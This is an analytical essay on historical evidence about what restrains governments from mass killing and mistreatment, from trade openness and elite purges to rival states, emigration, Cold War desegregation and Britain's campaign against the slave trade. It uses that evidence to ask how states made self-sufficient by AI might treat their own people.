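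They are also easy to misread as yearly risks. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, a working paper that re-examined her model, points out that genocide began in fewer than 3.5% of the years these countries spent in crisis, but in 28% of the episodes she analysed. Anyone who used her model to forecast the next year would predict about eight times too many genocides.

Hazlett found a more serious problem with the timing of Harff's data. When a crisis led to genocide, Harff used data from the year before the killing began, which could be long after the crisis started. For the other crises, she used data from around the start. Hazlett repeated the analysis using data from the year before every crisis began. Two of the six factors, earlier genocide and a minority elite, no longer had much predictive power. Trade openness became a stronger predictor. Halving openness multiplied the odds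 of genocide by about 2.4 in Harff's analysis and about 2.9 in Hazlett's.

Measuring trade before a crisis is useful because civil wars disrupt trade. If low trade beforehand still predicts killing during the crisis, the crisis can't have caused the low trade. But an earlier crisis or sanctions might have. When Harff applied her model to the world of 2001, Iraq was one of the countries with very low trade openness, partly because its government's earlier actions had led to more than ten years of United Nations sanctions.

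Other studies give less support. Hoeffler calls the evidence on trade mixed. One study in her survey, by Eck and Hultman, found no significant relationship between trade and one-sided violence against civilians from 1989 to 2004. Another, from 1997, found that a country's share of world trade didn't predict genocide or politicide. Neither study closely repeats Harff's test. Eck and Hultman also counted killings by rebels, and the 1997 study used share of world trade, which mostly measures the size of an economy. Singapore, for example, has a small share but a very open economy. Hazlett's test is much closer to Harff's, but it used almost the same episodes, so it can't show that the pattern holds elsewhere.

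### Why trading countries might kill less

Even if the pattern is real, foreign pressure may not be the reason for it. Harff thinks leaders of isolated states expect to get away with killing, which is an argument about outside pressure. But she also treats openness as a sign that a country's elite respects laws and fair dealing in business, and that the country has more resources for managing a crisis. Hazlett suggests that a trading country may have absorbed the international norm against genocide, or that its rulers may fear the cost of sanctions.

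Trade gives outsiders leverage only through the fear of sanctions. If that fear was what protected people, self-sufficiency would remove the protection. But if openness to trade was mainly a sign of honest courts and a competent government, a country could keep those while importing nothing, and its people might be no less safe.

Harff's other results do little to settle this. She also expected membership in international organisations to protect people, but it made no significant difference. She suggests that other states' willingness to act matters instead. She may be right, but openness doesn't measure that willingness either. Infant mortality, her measure of poverty, made no difference once a crisis had begun, so openness was probably not just a proxy for wealth.

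Trade openness could still be a proxy for country size. Large countries usually trade less relative to their output because they can buy more at home, and they may also contain more groups that a government might attack. Harff's final model of genocide does not include population.

Harff's expectations about individual countries have not all held up. She thought foreign investment would limit how Burma's rulers could deal with their opponents, and named the Muslims of Arakan among the groups at risk. Burma opened its economy after 2011, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2016. The next year the army killed thousands of those Muslims, the Rohingya, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Harff also expected trade to restrain China in the long run. China was the world's largest exporter when its government began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims in 2017, perhaps a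 million or more of them. Fear of losing trade did not prevent the detentions, though it may have helped keep the campaign from becoming mass killing.

Oil states can have very open economies, but their trade makes rulers less dependent on their own people. Hoeffler argues that armed groups are more likely to attack civilians they don't rely on for money, food and recruits. The worry about AI is similar, except that machines, rather than foreign money, would make rulers less dependent on their people.

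The evidence that governments are more violent toward civilians they don't rely on is suggestive but inconsistent. Hoeffler's survey cites a study of African governments that found more violence against civilians where there were oil or diamonds, and a worldwide study that found no significant link between natural resources and genocide. Hoeffler and Jean-Paul Azam found that African countries that received more foreign aid produced more refugees. They took this as a sign that aid had freed armies from relying on civilians, but donors may also have sent more money to countries where people were already fleeing.

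Salehyan, Siroky and Wood found that rebels with foreign sponsors generally abused civilians more. Rebels sponsored by a democracy abused them less, probably because human rights groups there put pressure on its government. Having several sponsors made the abuse worse, since no single sponsor could control the rebels by threatening to stop the money. So a group that depends on outside support may behave better if it has a single sponsor who cares about its victims.

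Even if trade gives outsiders power over a government, they have to attach conditions to the trade to use that power. Emilie Hafner-Burton tested this in *Trading Human Rights* (2005), using data on 177 countries from 1972 to 2002. Governments often became less repressive after joining trade agreements that tied market access or other benefits to respect for human rights and allowed members to withdraw those benefits. Agreements that mentioned human rights without attaching a penalty made no consistent difference, and neither did human rights treaties on their own.

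Her study concerns abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, so it covers much that the genocide studies leave out. Governments that accept enforceable terms may already intend to reform, which would make the terms look more effective than they are. But the contrast between the two kinds of trade agreement is what one would expect if the threat of losing something matters. It also suggests that heavy trade does little to help people if nobody will interrupt it on their behalf.

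### Civil war and concentrated power

If unchecked power makes governments kill, a hegemon should be the most dangerous state. The political scientist R. J. Rummel held a similar view, that "absolute Power kills absolutely". He attributed about three quarters of the 170 million killings by governments in the twentieth century to the Soviet Union, China and Nazi Germany.

In *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, a study covering 1949 to 1982, Krain (1997) found that the concentration of power mattered less than openings in the political system, such as civil wars, unconstitutional changes of government and decolonisation. Civil war was the most consistent predictor of whether a genocide or politicide would begin, and these openings also best explained how severe it became. At such times a government often faces a serious threat and has the chance to destroy the group it blames.

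On this evidence, a secure hegemon might start fewer mass killings than a weak state surrounded by enemies, because it would have no foreign war to fight and could probably stop a rebellion before it became a civil war.

But the choice of cases matters a great deal. Krain's and Harff's studies both begin after Hitler's killings and most of Stalin's. Harff's list also omits the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, presumably because the famine was not meant to destroy a particular group. It killed tens of millions of people in peacetime, under a government that no rebel army threatened. According to Hoeffler, Wayman and Tago found that autocracy and communism predicted mass killing when they used Rummel's data, which include indiscriminate killing, but not when they used Harff's.

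Krain's finding is therefore better evidence about when governments try to destroy a group than about how many people a secure government might kill through indifference or bad policy. The danger of such deaths may be greater in a state whose rulers don't need their people, because those rulers would have less reason to notice a famine and less to lose by letting it continue.

Researchers also disagree about whether strong states kill more. Hazlett found that, among countries already in crisis, those that produced more iron and steel were less likely to commit genocide. He thinks weak states turn to massacre because it lets them fight rebels with few resources. *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It uses a measure of state failure that doesn't count violence, and allows for mass killing causing state failure as well as resulting from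 it. It finds that failed states have been less likely to begin a genocide or politicide since 1946, which suggests that mass killing requires a government capable of organising it.

An AI-run state would combine the two kinds of strength. It could defeat rebels without massacring the villages that fed them, but it could also organise a massacre more easily than any past government. Hazlett's work gives one hint about which would matter more. Countries with larger armies were more likely to commit genocide where little limited the ruler's power, and less likely to where the limits were stronger. But that model fits nine variables to only 33 genocides. It also implies that limits on a ruler increase the risk when the army is small, which is another reason for caution.

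### Killing to defeat rivals inside the regime

Leaders also kill outsiders to defeat their own colleagues. Van der Maat (2020), in *Genocidal Consolidation*, observes that in roughly 40% of episodes of mass violence, the killing took place in areas the government already controlled, far from any guerrillas. In many of these cases, the leader was also purging senior members of his own regime. Doing both at once looks reckless, since a purge can provoke a coup and a massacre a rebellion.

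Van der Maat argues that the massacre makes the purge possible. A leader who moves directly against powerful rivals may lose, so he instead arms militias that the rivals don't control and lets the militias attack and rob an unpopular group. Local officials must then help, stand aside or resist. Those who resist reveal which side they are on, and the militias kill or replace them. Once the rivals have lost their supporters this way, the leader can remove them. In Rwanda in 1994, resistance to the genocide was strongest where moderate Hutu politicians dominated, but the extremists took control of the Hutu state within about two weeks.

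Van der Maat tested whether rivalry within the elite predicts mass killing in non-democracies from 1950 to 2004, leaving out rich and very small countries. He counted only violence that killed at least 10,000 people a year, and he treated coups, coup attempts and rumours of coups as signs of elite rivalry. Mass killing of this kind began after 2.05% of the years with such signs and 0.26% of the years without them, a ratio of almost eight to one. For a large country with guerrilla activity, such as Indonesia before 1998, his model gives a yearly risk of 1% without elite rivalry and 5.6% with it. Signs of elite rivalry did not significantly predict massacres aimed at guerrillas.

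He also found that leaders purged powerful rivals in half of the years with this kind of killing, compared with 13% of other years. This fits his account better than it fits the idea that such leaders were simply fanatics, who would have had little reason to kill and purge at the same time.

The weakness is that there were only 12 onsets, six in each group. If historians decided that two of the six supposed elite conflicts had been harmless gossip, the ratio would fall from eight to about four. The measure of elite rivalry also can't distinguish real plots from ones a leader invented to excuse what he already meant to do.

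Killing of this kind requires no foreign enemy, so it could happen inside a hegemon or inside any state in a balance of power. It is also hard to deter from outside. Van der Maat notes that such leaders accept a greater risk of rebellion or foreign intervention because they fear their colleagues more. Few sanctions would deter a ruler who thinks the killing will save his life.

Automation might eventually remove this motive, since a ruler who relied on obedient machines would have no powerful generals to outmanoeuvre. The transition could be more dangerous, because generals who saw that machines were about to replace them would have strong reason to attempt a coup while they still commanded soldiers, and the ruler would know it. The state would probably still need foreign chips and equipment then, so outsiders would have more leverage than they would ever have again. But the ruler would be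 too frightened of his own colleagues to give it much weight.

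## Unrivalled empires and competing states in long-run history

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but Rome and imperial China each ruled most of the world their subjects could reach. Modern statistics on mass killing don't cover any such state, so evidence about life under a hegemon has to come from much earlier history. That history also gives some idea of how often rivals stop a hegemon from emerging.

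### How often rivals have stopped a would-be hegemon

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others will nearly always check it, either by allying against it or by copying its methods and catching up. The usual examples are Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, who all faced coalitions and lost. But scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe, so its successes there are weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

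*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) contains eight case studies. They cover Assyria and the ancient Middle East, Persia and the Greek cities, the rise of Rome (two studies), ancient India, China before 221 BC, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

They counted a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it militarily and politically, even if a few outsiders stayed free, as the Parthians did in Rome's time. By hegemony they meant effective control over other states' foreign policy. This definition doesn't cover how a state treats its own people, but a ruler with that much control could stop his neighbours from objecting to what he did at home. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to stop the potential hegemon, so a state that joined the strongest power to defeat a local enemy didn't count,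 because it was helping the hegemon.

These cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books and found strong grounds in them for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations. Eight selected cases can't reliably show how often balancing fails, and rivals did sometimes win, as the Greek cities did against Persia in 480 and 479 BC. But the cases do show that Europe's long avoidance of a single ruler wasn't the result of a general law.

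Kaufman and his co-editors give several reasons why balancing might fail. Stopping a hegemon benefits every threatened state, including those that don't fight, so each would rather let others do it. Governments may not recognise the main threat in time. Copying a rival's reforms usually hurts powerful people, who resist. States can also seek help against one threat from a more dangerous power. Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Macedon in 201 BC, and by 146 BC Rome controlled Greece.

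Europe may have been lucky in its geography. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that new powers from the edges of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance of power. The system now covers the planet, so no large power remains outside it to check a new hegemon.

A balance of power can last for centuries and then fail for good, as it did in China. Political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. For more than three centuries, five Chinese states tried to dominate the others and failed. Then Qin, a weak western state, began reforms in 356 BC, and by 221 BC it had conquered all the others.

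During those years Qin started 51 wars involving great powers, and the other states formed an alliance in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise. Meanwhile, its six main targets attacked one another in 27 of the period's 95 great-power wars.

Qin also used offers and bribes to divide its opponents. In 312 BC its king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned attacks and lost 600 *li* of his own territory. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin, which then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance broke up.

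A country with a large lead in AI could also make each rival a separate offer, such as access to its models in return for staying out of an alliance against it. A rival might accept even if it distrusted the leader, as long as it expected another country to be the next target.

Hui thinks the way governments raised armies helps explain why conquest succeeded in China. Qin built an administration that reached down to individual households, so it could tax and conscript them directly. Many European kings hired mercenaries, borrowed from financiers and sold public offices. These methods produced armies quickly but later weakened the state and made lasting conquest harder. A government with automated officials would be much more like Qin than like these European kingdoms, since it wouldn't need contractors.

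### Whether competition made rulers milder

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe eventually benefited from Rome's fall because nobody managed to rebuild the empire. Rome had ruled roughly four fifths of Europe's people, and no later state governed a comparable share for long. In Scheidel's simplified model, quoted in michaelgheller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, the states that followed did not differ dramatically in capability. He believes that competition between these states, and bargaining within them between rulers and other groups, eventually led to modern economic growth. Most of China, by contrast, kept returning to rule by one empire.

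Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) praises the scholarship but finds the argument unconvincing. *Unified China and Divided Europe* argues that China faced a severe threat of invasion from one direction, which favoured a single central state, while Europe faced a wider variety of threats and stayed divided.

Economic growth is poor evidence about cruelty, whatever caused it in Europe. A VoxEU column reports an apparent consensus that Europe's political division did great harm through war, protectionism and failed coordination, but brought benefits that outweighed the harm in the very long run. Millions of people died in the Thirty Years' War before those benefits arrived.

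Qin's rulers became harsher in order to compete with other states, which counts against the idea that competition makes rulers kinder. They gave land to every registered man and then taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence. Hui cites an estimate that the burden was nearly two thirds of a household's output, though nobody has analysed it systematically. Soldiers who won battles received land, honours and servants, while those who deserted, surrendered or lost could face torture or death.

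Competition also gave commoners some bargaining power, since armies needed them, and the land grants were one result. Warring States Project's *Toward Citizenship* suggests that by the end of the fourth century BC, states and commoners were reaching an accommodation that resembled citizenship, and that the initial motive was military. Better treatment of this kind depends on both rivalry and a need for soldiers, and an automated army would remove the need for soldiers even though the rivalry remained.

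Talented people could move between the Chinese states, but competition for them did not always make the states gentler. Shang Yang came from Wei when Qin's ruler was recruiting able outsiders, and he designed Qin's reforms, including some of its harshest laws. He later captured a Wei commander by inviting him to peace talks. When he lost his protector in 338 BC, he fled back towards Wei, but Wei turned him away because of that trick, according to the historian Sima Qian. Qin's rulers then killed him.

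Rule in China became milder for a time after the competition between states ended, though not at once. Qin's unified empire was brutal and fell to rebels within about fifteen years. Its successor, the Han dynasty, had no equal among settled states. In 167 BC the Han emperor Wen abolished punishments by mutilation, and his son later set the land tax at one thirtieth of the harvest, though other taxes and compulsory labour were heavier. The Han still faced a dangerous enemy in the Xiongnu, nomads on the northern steppe. When the next emperor went to war with them, he raised taxes and took over the salt and iron trades to pay for the war.

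The early Han emperors had good reason to be careful, because rebels had just destroyed the Qin dynasty. Their example shows that a hegemon can be mild when its subjects are dangerous, but it is weak evidence of how a hegemon would treat subjects who could not threaten it.

Rome committed atrocities both before and after it outgrew its rivals. In 167 BC, while it was still taking control of the Greek world, its army plundered seventy towns in Epirus and reportedly enslaved 150,000 people. Rome had no equal by AD 132, when Jews in Judaea revolted. The revolt fell in the middle of the period that Gibbon considered the happiest in human history. No foreign power came to help the rebels, and the Roman historian Cassius Dio later wrote that 580,000 of them died in the fighting alone, a figure that nobody can verify.

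Europe's competing kingdoms were no gentler towards people they conquered or bought. Their ships took about 12.5 million enslaved people from Africa, and rivalry encouraged the trade. Through the War of the Spanish Succession, Britain won a contract in 1713 to supply Spain's colonies with 4,800 enslaved people a year. Enslaved people could not threaten to take their labour elsewhere, so competition between states gave planters little reason to treat them better.

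In a few places, rivalry between empires did give enslaved people somewhere to run. In 1693 the Spanish crown offered freedom to those who escaped from English colonies to Florida and became Catholics, partly to weaken the English. Some of them later settled at Fort Mose, near St Augustine, and helped to defend the Spanish colony. Spain held large numbers of slaves itself, so it made the offer more out of rivalry than out of any objection to slavery.

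### Competing for people who can leave

Competition probably restrained rulers most when their subjects could take their work and taxes across a border. Karayalcin (2008), in *Divided We Stand, United We Fall*, calls this the Hume–North–Jones mechanism, after the philosopher David Hume and the economic historians Douglass North and Eric Jones. A ruler whose subjects can move to a neighbouring state has to offer them better terms or lose some of them and the taxes they pay, a risk he doesn't face if they can't leave.

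As a simplified example, suppose a subject produces 100 a year wherever he lives. A neighbouring ruler would take 30 of it, and moving would cost 20. The subject would have 50 left if he moved, so he does better by leaving if his present ruler takes more than 50. If moving became free, that limit would fall to 30. If the border closed, the subject's ability to leave would no longer limit what the ruler could take, although the ruler would still have to leave him enough to live and work.

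The same calculation can include bad treatment as well as taxes. If the home ruler takes 40 in tax, and the subject would give up another 15 to escape the risk of arbitrary arrest, the total is 55 and he will leave. The limit protects people with little to lose by moving, such as a printer or a merchant with money abroad, much better than it protects a farmer with a field and elderly parents.

Karayalcin (2005), a working-paper version of the article, has a fuller model. Rulers tax their subjects and spend part of the revenue on roads, courts, security and other services that make the subjects more productive. A ruler whose subjects cannot leave still limits taxes, because heavy taxes discourage investment and reduce his future income. In the paper's baseline example, he takes 38% of output and keeps just under 5% of output for himself. If subjects can move freely, any ruler who kept something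 for himself would lose them all to a neighbour who didn't. The tax is then about 33%, all of it spent on services.

The benefit of competition is fairly small in that example. A captive population would gain about as much if its ruler thought further ahead. If the ruler discounts the future at 6% a year instead of 3%, perhaps because he fears a coup, he takes 43% and keeps nearly 10% of output for himself.

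Real rulers did compete for people. In 1106 the Archbishop of Bremen made a contract with Dutch peasants to settle marshland by the River Weser, and such settlers could expect low rents and a good deal of self-government. Around 1400, English landlords usually failed to recover tenants who ran away, because other landlords wanted them. In 1763 Catherine the Great offered newcomers to Russia thirty years free of dues, as well as freedom of religion and self-government. (The millions of serfs already in Russia got none of this.)

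The fates of two rich men show how a border could protect someone from his ruler. Michael Cantacuzenus made a fortune under the Ottoman sultans, but in 1578 the sultan had him hanged without trial outside his own palace and took his property. A century earlier, Charles VII of France had arrested his financier Jacques Coeur and seized his property, but Coeur escaped from prison and reached Rome, where the pope welcomed him. The border probably saved Coeur's life, although it had not made the French king respect his rights.

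Religious minorities had a similar experience. When Louis XIV withdrew toleration from France's Protestants in 1685, he forbade most of them to leave, and well over 100,000 left anyway. Brandenburg offered them tax exemptions and help settling. France lost skilled workers and taxpayers, as the mechanism implies, but Louis did not change his mind. Spain had expelled its Jews in 1492, and many found refuge in the Ottoman Empire, which Karayalcin treats as one of the empires where rulers faced little competition for their subjects.

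The evidence on taxes is less clear than the mechanism would suggest. Karayalcin cites an estimate that Ottoman Egypt took between a third and a half of its people's income, compared with only about 3% in England in the late seventeenth century. But the Dutch government took about a quarter, and China's basic land tax took only 5% or 6% of the main grain harvest. He points out that Chinese officials collected much more illegally, and that landlords in one rich region took 40% to 50% of the summer crop. But English tenants also paid rent, which the 3% figure excludes. England's taxes then rose several-fold over the next century or so, mainly to pay for wars against France.

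Karayalcin's better evidence comes from the same states at different times. The early Ottomans generally taxed less than the Balkan and Middle Eastern rulers they replaced, and taxes in Mughal India rose during the seventeenth century from the level set by the emperor Akbar. Both are consistent with rulers seeking their subjects' support while expanding and extracting more from them later. But new conquerors have other reasons to demand little at first, and Qin raised its demands while it still had rivals.

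The Ottomans also had powerful rivals throughout, including the Habsburgs and the Safavids of Persia. In Karayalcin's model, an empire is a state that people can't leave, and it can have enemies on every side. Parts of eastern Europe came close to this when nobles stopped towns from sheltering runaway serfs. East Germany had a much richer rival next door, but it walled off West Berlin in 1961, after more than two and a half million people had left. A balance of power therefore gives subjects a chance of escape only if governments can't close their borders or choose not to.

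### When no ruler needs more subjects

In Karayalcin's model, even the ruler of an empire needs enough subjects to support, among other things, an army that can keep his country independent. If machines did the farming and the fighting, the number he needs could fall close to zero.

Suppose the subject who used to produce 100 now produces only 5, because machines do nearly everything he did. His government spends 20 on his food, housing and policing, so it would save a net 15 if he left. The limit of 50 disappears, because his departure would no longer be a loss to the ruler. The ruler also no longer cares that harsh treatment discourages the subject from working or investing.

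The neighbour also loses its financial incentive to attract newcomers. It used to collect 30 in tax from each one. At the same tax rate it would now collect 1.5 and have to spend perhaps 20. Catherine the Great would have had little reason to invite anyone on those terms. Open borders would still save the people who crossed them, but states would have to keep them open out of kindness or to embarrass a rival.

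Governments would keep competing for whatever produced their wealth. Adam Smith observed that the owner of capital may move it abroad if his country taxes him oppressively, and the owners of robots and chips could likewise threaten to build their next factory elsewhere. They might win low taxes and fair courts for themselves. People who owned nothing could make no such threat, except for a few with rare skills that machines still lacked.

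*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the stronger claim that competition could start to penalise states that spend on their people. A government that pays for pensions and hospitals has less left for data centres, factories and weapons than a rival that lets its people starve. Much of this spending used to pay for itself, but it no longer would if people added almost nothing to production, and the kinder state might fall behind. Competition has removed freer states before. In ancient India, the kingdom of Magadha conquered the Vajjian confederacy, whose members governed themselves through assemblies.

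The size of the penalty would depend on how spending on people grows. Suppose two states each start with an output of 100, and every 10 they invest adds 4 to the next year's output. The first invests everything and grows by 40% a year. The second spends a fifth of its output on its people each year and invests the rest, so it grows by 32%. The first is 1.8 times as large after ten years and 3.2 times as large after twenty.

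But the second state might instead spend a fixed 20 a year, enough to keep a stable population at the same standard of living. The first state would then never be more than 25% larger. After ten years, the 20 would be less than 1% of the second state's output. This seems the best reply to the claim, because a very rich state could keep its people comfortable at a cost that hardly slowed its growth.

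The reply is weaker if growth accelerates as economies get bigger. In Davidson's growth model, a lead of 25% could turn into an enormous one. A smaller state might still be safe if it could deter an attack. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, but its nuclear weapons protect it. People might also want their share to rise with the country's wealth, or live on land that the machines could use, and then the cost of looking after them would rise too.

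A government that can afford to look after its people may still have no reason to, and a ruler who disliked a minority could starve it even if feeding it cost almost nothing. For governments that do want to look after people, the danger is greatest in the first few years, when the cost is still a large share of output and a small lead over rivals seems to matter most. Rivals could agree to keep paying for their people's basic needs during that time. Such a promise might be easier to check than a limit on AI research because millions of people would notice if the payments stopped, though they would still need to be able to tell someone abroad.

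## Three cases in which outside powers changed how people were treated

Outsiders have sometimes changed how a government treats people, and those cases help show which steps self-sufficiency would block. American officials backed desegregation partly because racism was losing their country support abroad. Britain used warships to pressure Brazil into ending its slave imports. Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge, who were killing Cambodians on a huge scale. All three cases ended in change, so they show that outside pressure can work but not how often it does. Outside powers usually don't come to help. Kaufmann and Pape note in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that the United States passed up a chance to bomb Auschwitz and left Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers.

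### American racism as a Cold War liability

In July 1946 a mob in Monroe, Georgia, murdered four Black people, one of whom had just come out of jail after a fight with a white man. Within weeks the Soviet periodical *Trud* described the killings, using reports from American newspapers. In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, the legal historian Mary Dudziak (1988) used State Department records to trace how such stories spread and how American officials responded.

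By 1949 the American embassy in Moscow considered the treatment of Black Americans one of the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. An official there thought the Soviet government did not want to help the victims. He was probably right, but the propaganda worked anyway, because much of it was true and other countries could see that for themselves. In 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused to let Haiti's agriculture minister, who had been invited to a conference there, stay or eat with the other guests. He went home, and Haiti's ambassador protested. A Dutch official told American diplomats that racism was an extremely effective theme for their opponents in Europe, and even more so in Asia.

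The State Department first tried to improve the country's image without changing how it treated Black Americans. It sent Black speakers abroad and placed reassuring articles in foreign newspapers. President Truman also asked Congress for civil rights laws, but Congress wouldn't pass them. The Justice Department turned to the courts, and in the late 1940s it began telling the Supreme Court that segregation was hurting American foreign policy. In a case about segregated railway dining cars, its lawyers quoted a Soviet magazine's story about an injured Black woman who could not go to a nearby whites-only hospital.

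The department made the same argument in December 1952 in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which challenged segregated schools. It warned that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and raises doubts even among friendly nations, in a passage quoted in Inkstick's *Foreign Policy Lessons from Brown v. Board of Education*. Its lawyers also used a letter from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who wrote that the damage to foreign relations had become "progressively greater" (Legal History Blog, 2009). In May 1954 the Court unanimously ruled against school segregation.

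The ruling improved the country's reputation at once but did much less for Black children. Ten years later, just over 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The share rose quickly only after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools. A government that mainly wants to look better abroad may lose interest once it has a good announcement to make. But foreign opinion could still matter when the ruling met resistance. When President Eisenhower sent troops to protect Black pupils in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, he told Americans that their enemies were gloating over the trouble.

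Foreign protest did little when the decision-maker had no reason to care about it. In 1946 a Mississippi court sentenced two fourteen-year-old Black boys to death for murdering their white employer. By mid-January 1947 the American embassy in London had received 302 protests, some of them petitions with hundreds of signatures, and three members of Parliament had telegraphed Truman. The governor refused to spare the boys. He answered to the state's white voters, and the embarrassment fell on diplomats who had no power over him.

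The Cold War also helped segregationists, who called integration a Communist plot. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading civil rights organisation, felt it had to prove its loyalty. In 1950 its members told its board to root out Communist influence and, if necessary, expel branches under Communist control. In 1951 William Patterson, who led the more radical Civil Rights Congress, took the United Nations a petition that listed 153 killings and accused the United States of genocide. The State Department seized his passport when he came home. The United Nations took no action on the petition. It had also taken none in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed investigating a similar petition from the NAACP.

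The US government therefore tried to show foreigners that it was making progress, while punishing some of the people who told foreigners how bad things still were. It's hard to say whether Black Americans gained more from Cold War pressure on the government than they lost from the government's attacks on their most radical organisations.

Dudziak treats foreign policy as one critical motive among several. Truman's adviser Clark Clifford told him in 1947 that Black votes could help decide the next election, and some officials believed in equal rights. The NAACP's lawyers had spent years building the cases that reached the Supreme Court. All these influences favored civil rights reform, so nobody can measure exactly how much each contributed. The foreign policy motive is clearest in the government's decision to take part in the school case and in its arguments there. The evidence that foreign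 policy changed the justices' votes is weaker, since their opinion didn't mention it.

The United States in the 1950s was about as close as any country to being a self-sufficient power with secure weapons. Exports were only about 5% of its output, nobody could invade it, and it had nuclear weapons. Its reputation still mattered because it wanted things it could not get through industry or weapons, such as allies, military bases and friendly governments in newly independent countries. The penalty for racism was modest but almost certain, because it came from people reading the news and thinking less of the United States, and did not depend on a foreign government deciding to impose it.

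An AI-empowered state might still care about its reputation if it wanted other countries on its side. But it would have less need for foreign bases if its machines could reach anywhere from home, and less need for allies if it could win without them. Foreign criticism also depends on news of abuses getting out. Soviet writers learned about lynchings from a free American press, and the American government had courts and elections through which embarrassment could lead to change. A ruler who had shut down the free press, courts and elections could respond to foreign criticism by hiding the evidence.

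### Britain against the slave trade

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, when it had more to lose than any other country. Its ships had carried 52% of the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape explain that the British expected other countries to follow quickly. Most signed promises to stop but continued trading. Between 1811 and 1850, slavers still shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade.

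Britain tried to stop slave ships at sea, but in peacetime its captains generally had no right to search a foreign vessel without a treaty. When one country agreed to searches, slavers used another country's flag, often that of the United States. The squadron off West Africa grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) estimates that the campaign captured some 1,600 ships and freed 150,000 people, but that the patrols reduced the trade only modestly. Slavers carried roughly 2.1 million people across the Atlantic in the four decades up to 1850.

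The decisive change came in Brazil, by then the largest remaining buyer. Brazil had promised Britain in an 1826 treaty that it would end the trade, and it banned slave imports in 1831 but hardly enforced the ban. When Brazil moved to withdraw from the treaty in 1845, the British Parliament authorised the navy to search Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships and depots on shore, and some of the crews chased slavers inland. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and enforced it. Slave imports fell from more than 50,000 people in 1849 to a few thousand in 1851, and almost stopped the year after.

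Brazil depended on exporting coffee by sea, borrowed money in London, and had no navy that could protect its ports from Britain's. It was also close to war with Juan Manuel de Rosas, the ruler of Buenos Aires, and could not fight Britain as well. A British blockade would have hurt Brazil's government far more than losing the slave trade.

Brazil also had domestic reasons for the change. Many planters were in debt to slave traders, and heavy imports in the late 1840s had left them well supplied with enslaved workers. Some Brazilians feared slave revolts, and many blamed slave ships for an outbreak of yellow fever in 1849 and 1850. These reasons may explain why the new law lasted. But Brazil had largely ignored its own ban for nineteen years and then acted within three months of the attacks on its harbours, so British force probably determined the timing.

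Even this success left much of the cruelty in place. Brazil kept slavery itself until 1888, and owners began selling more people from the north-east to coffee plantations further south. The British navy could intercept slave ships at sea, but it had no comparable way to reach people already on plantations. Foreign pressure may work best on cruelty that has to cross a border, and a self-sufficient state could confine all of its cruelty to its own territory.

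### What it cost Britain, and why it paid

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease. Only 0.05% of national income a year went on policing other countries through naval, legal and diplomatic work. Rich countries gave several times that share in foreign aid at the end of the twentieth century. Most of the rest of the 1.8% came from giving up business in slaves and from the decline of Britain's sugar colonies once they lost their supply of enslaved workers.

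Britain, the strongest naval power of the day, could therefore afford to stop foreign slavers. It still needed a motive, which Kaufmann and Pape trace to domestic politics. Dissenters, who were Protestants outside the Church of England, led the antislavery movement. Many of them believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and they saw the planters as part of the same corrupt establishment that denied Dissenters equal rights at home. After the electoral reform of 1832, they made up about 21% of voters, which was usually more than the gap between the two main parties, so neither party could safely ignore them.

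In 1841 the British government fell after proposing to let in cheaper foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Parliament let the sugar in five years later, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply. British shoppers were now paying for the slave trade while British sailors died trying to stop it. The antislavery movement could get warships sent to Africa more reliably than it could get the public to pay more for sugar.

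*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, puts more weight on diplomacy. It describes a growing international consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a crime against humanity, and a network of treaties that allowed countries to act on that view, using force if necessary. The treaties mattered because they gave British captains the legal right to search more ships, but they did not make Brazil comply in the 1840s and could not bind a strong state that refused to sign. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same campaign that governments should use force sparingly and look for alternatives, without expecting the alternatives to be easy.

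Britain was much more careful with countries that could hurt it. In 1841 it claimed the right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. The same year, French anger over searches began to damage relations between the two countries, and by 1845 Britain had agreed to suspend its search treaty with France. In 1858 Britain started seizing slave ships in Cuban waters but stopped after another harsh American reaction, because Britain feared that the United States might take Cuba. The United States accepted searches only in 1862, during its civil war, when Abraham Lincoln's government badly wanted to keep Britain from siding with the South.

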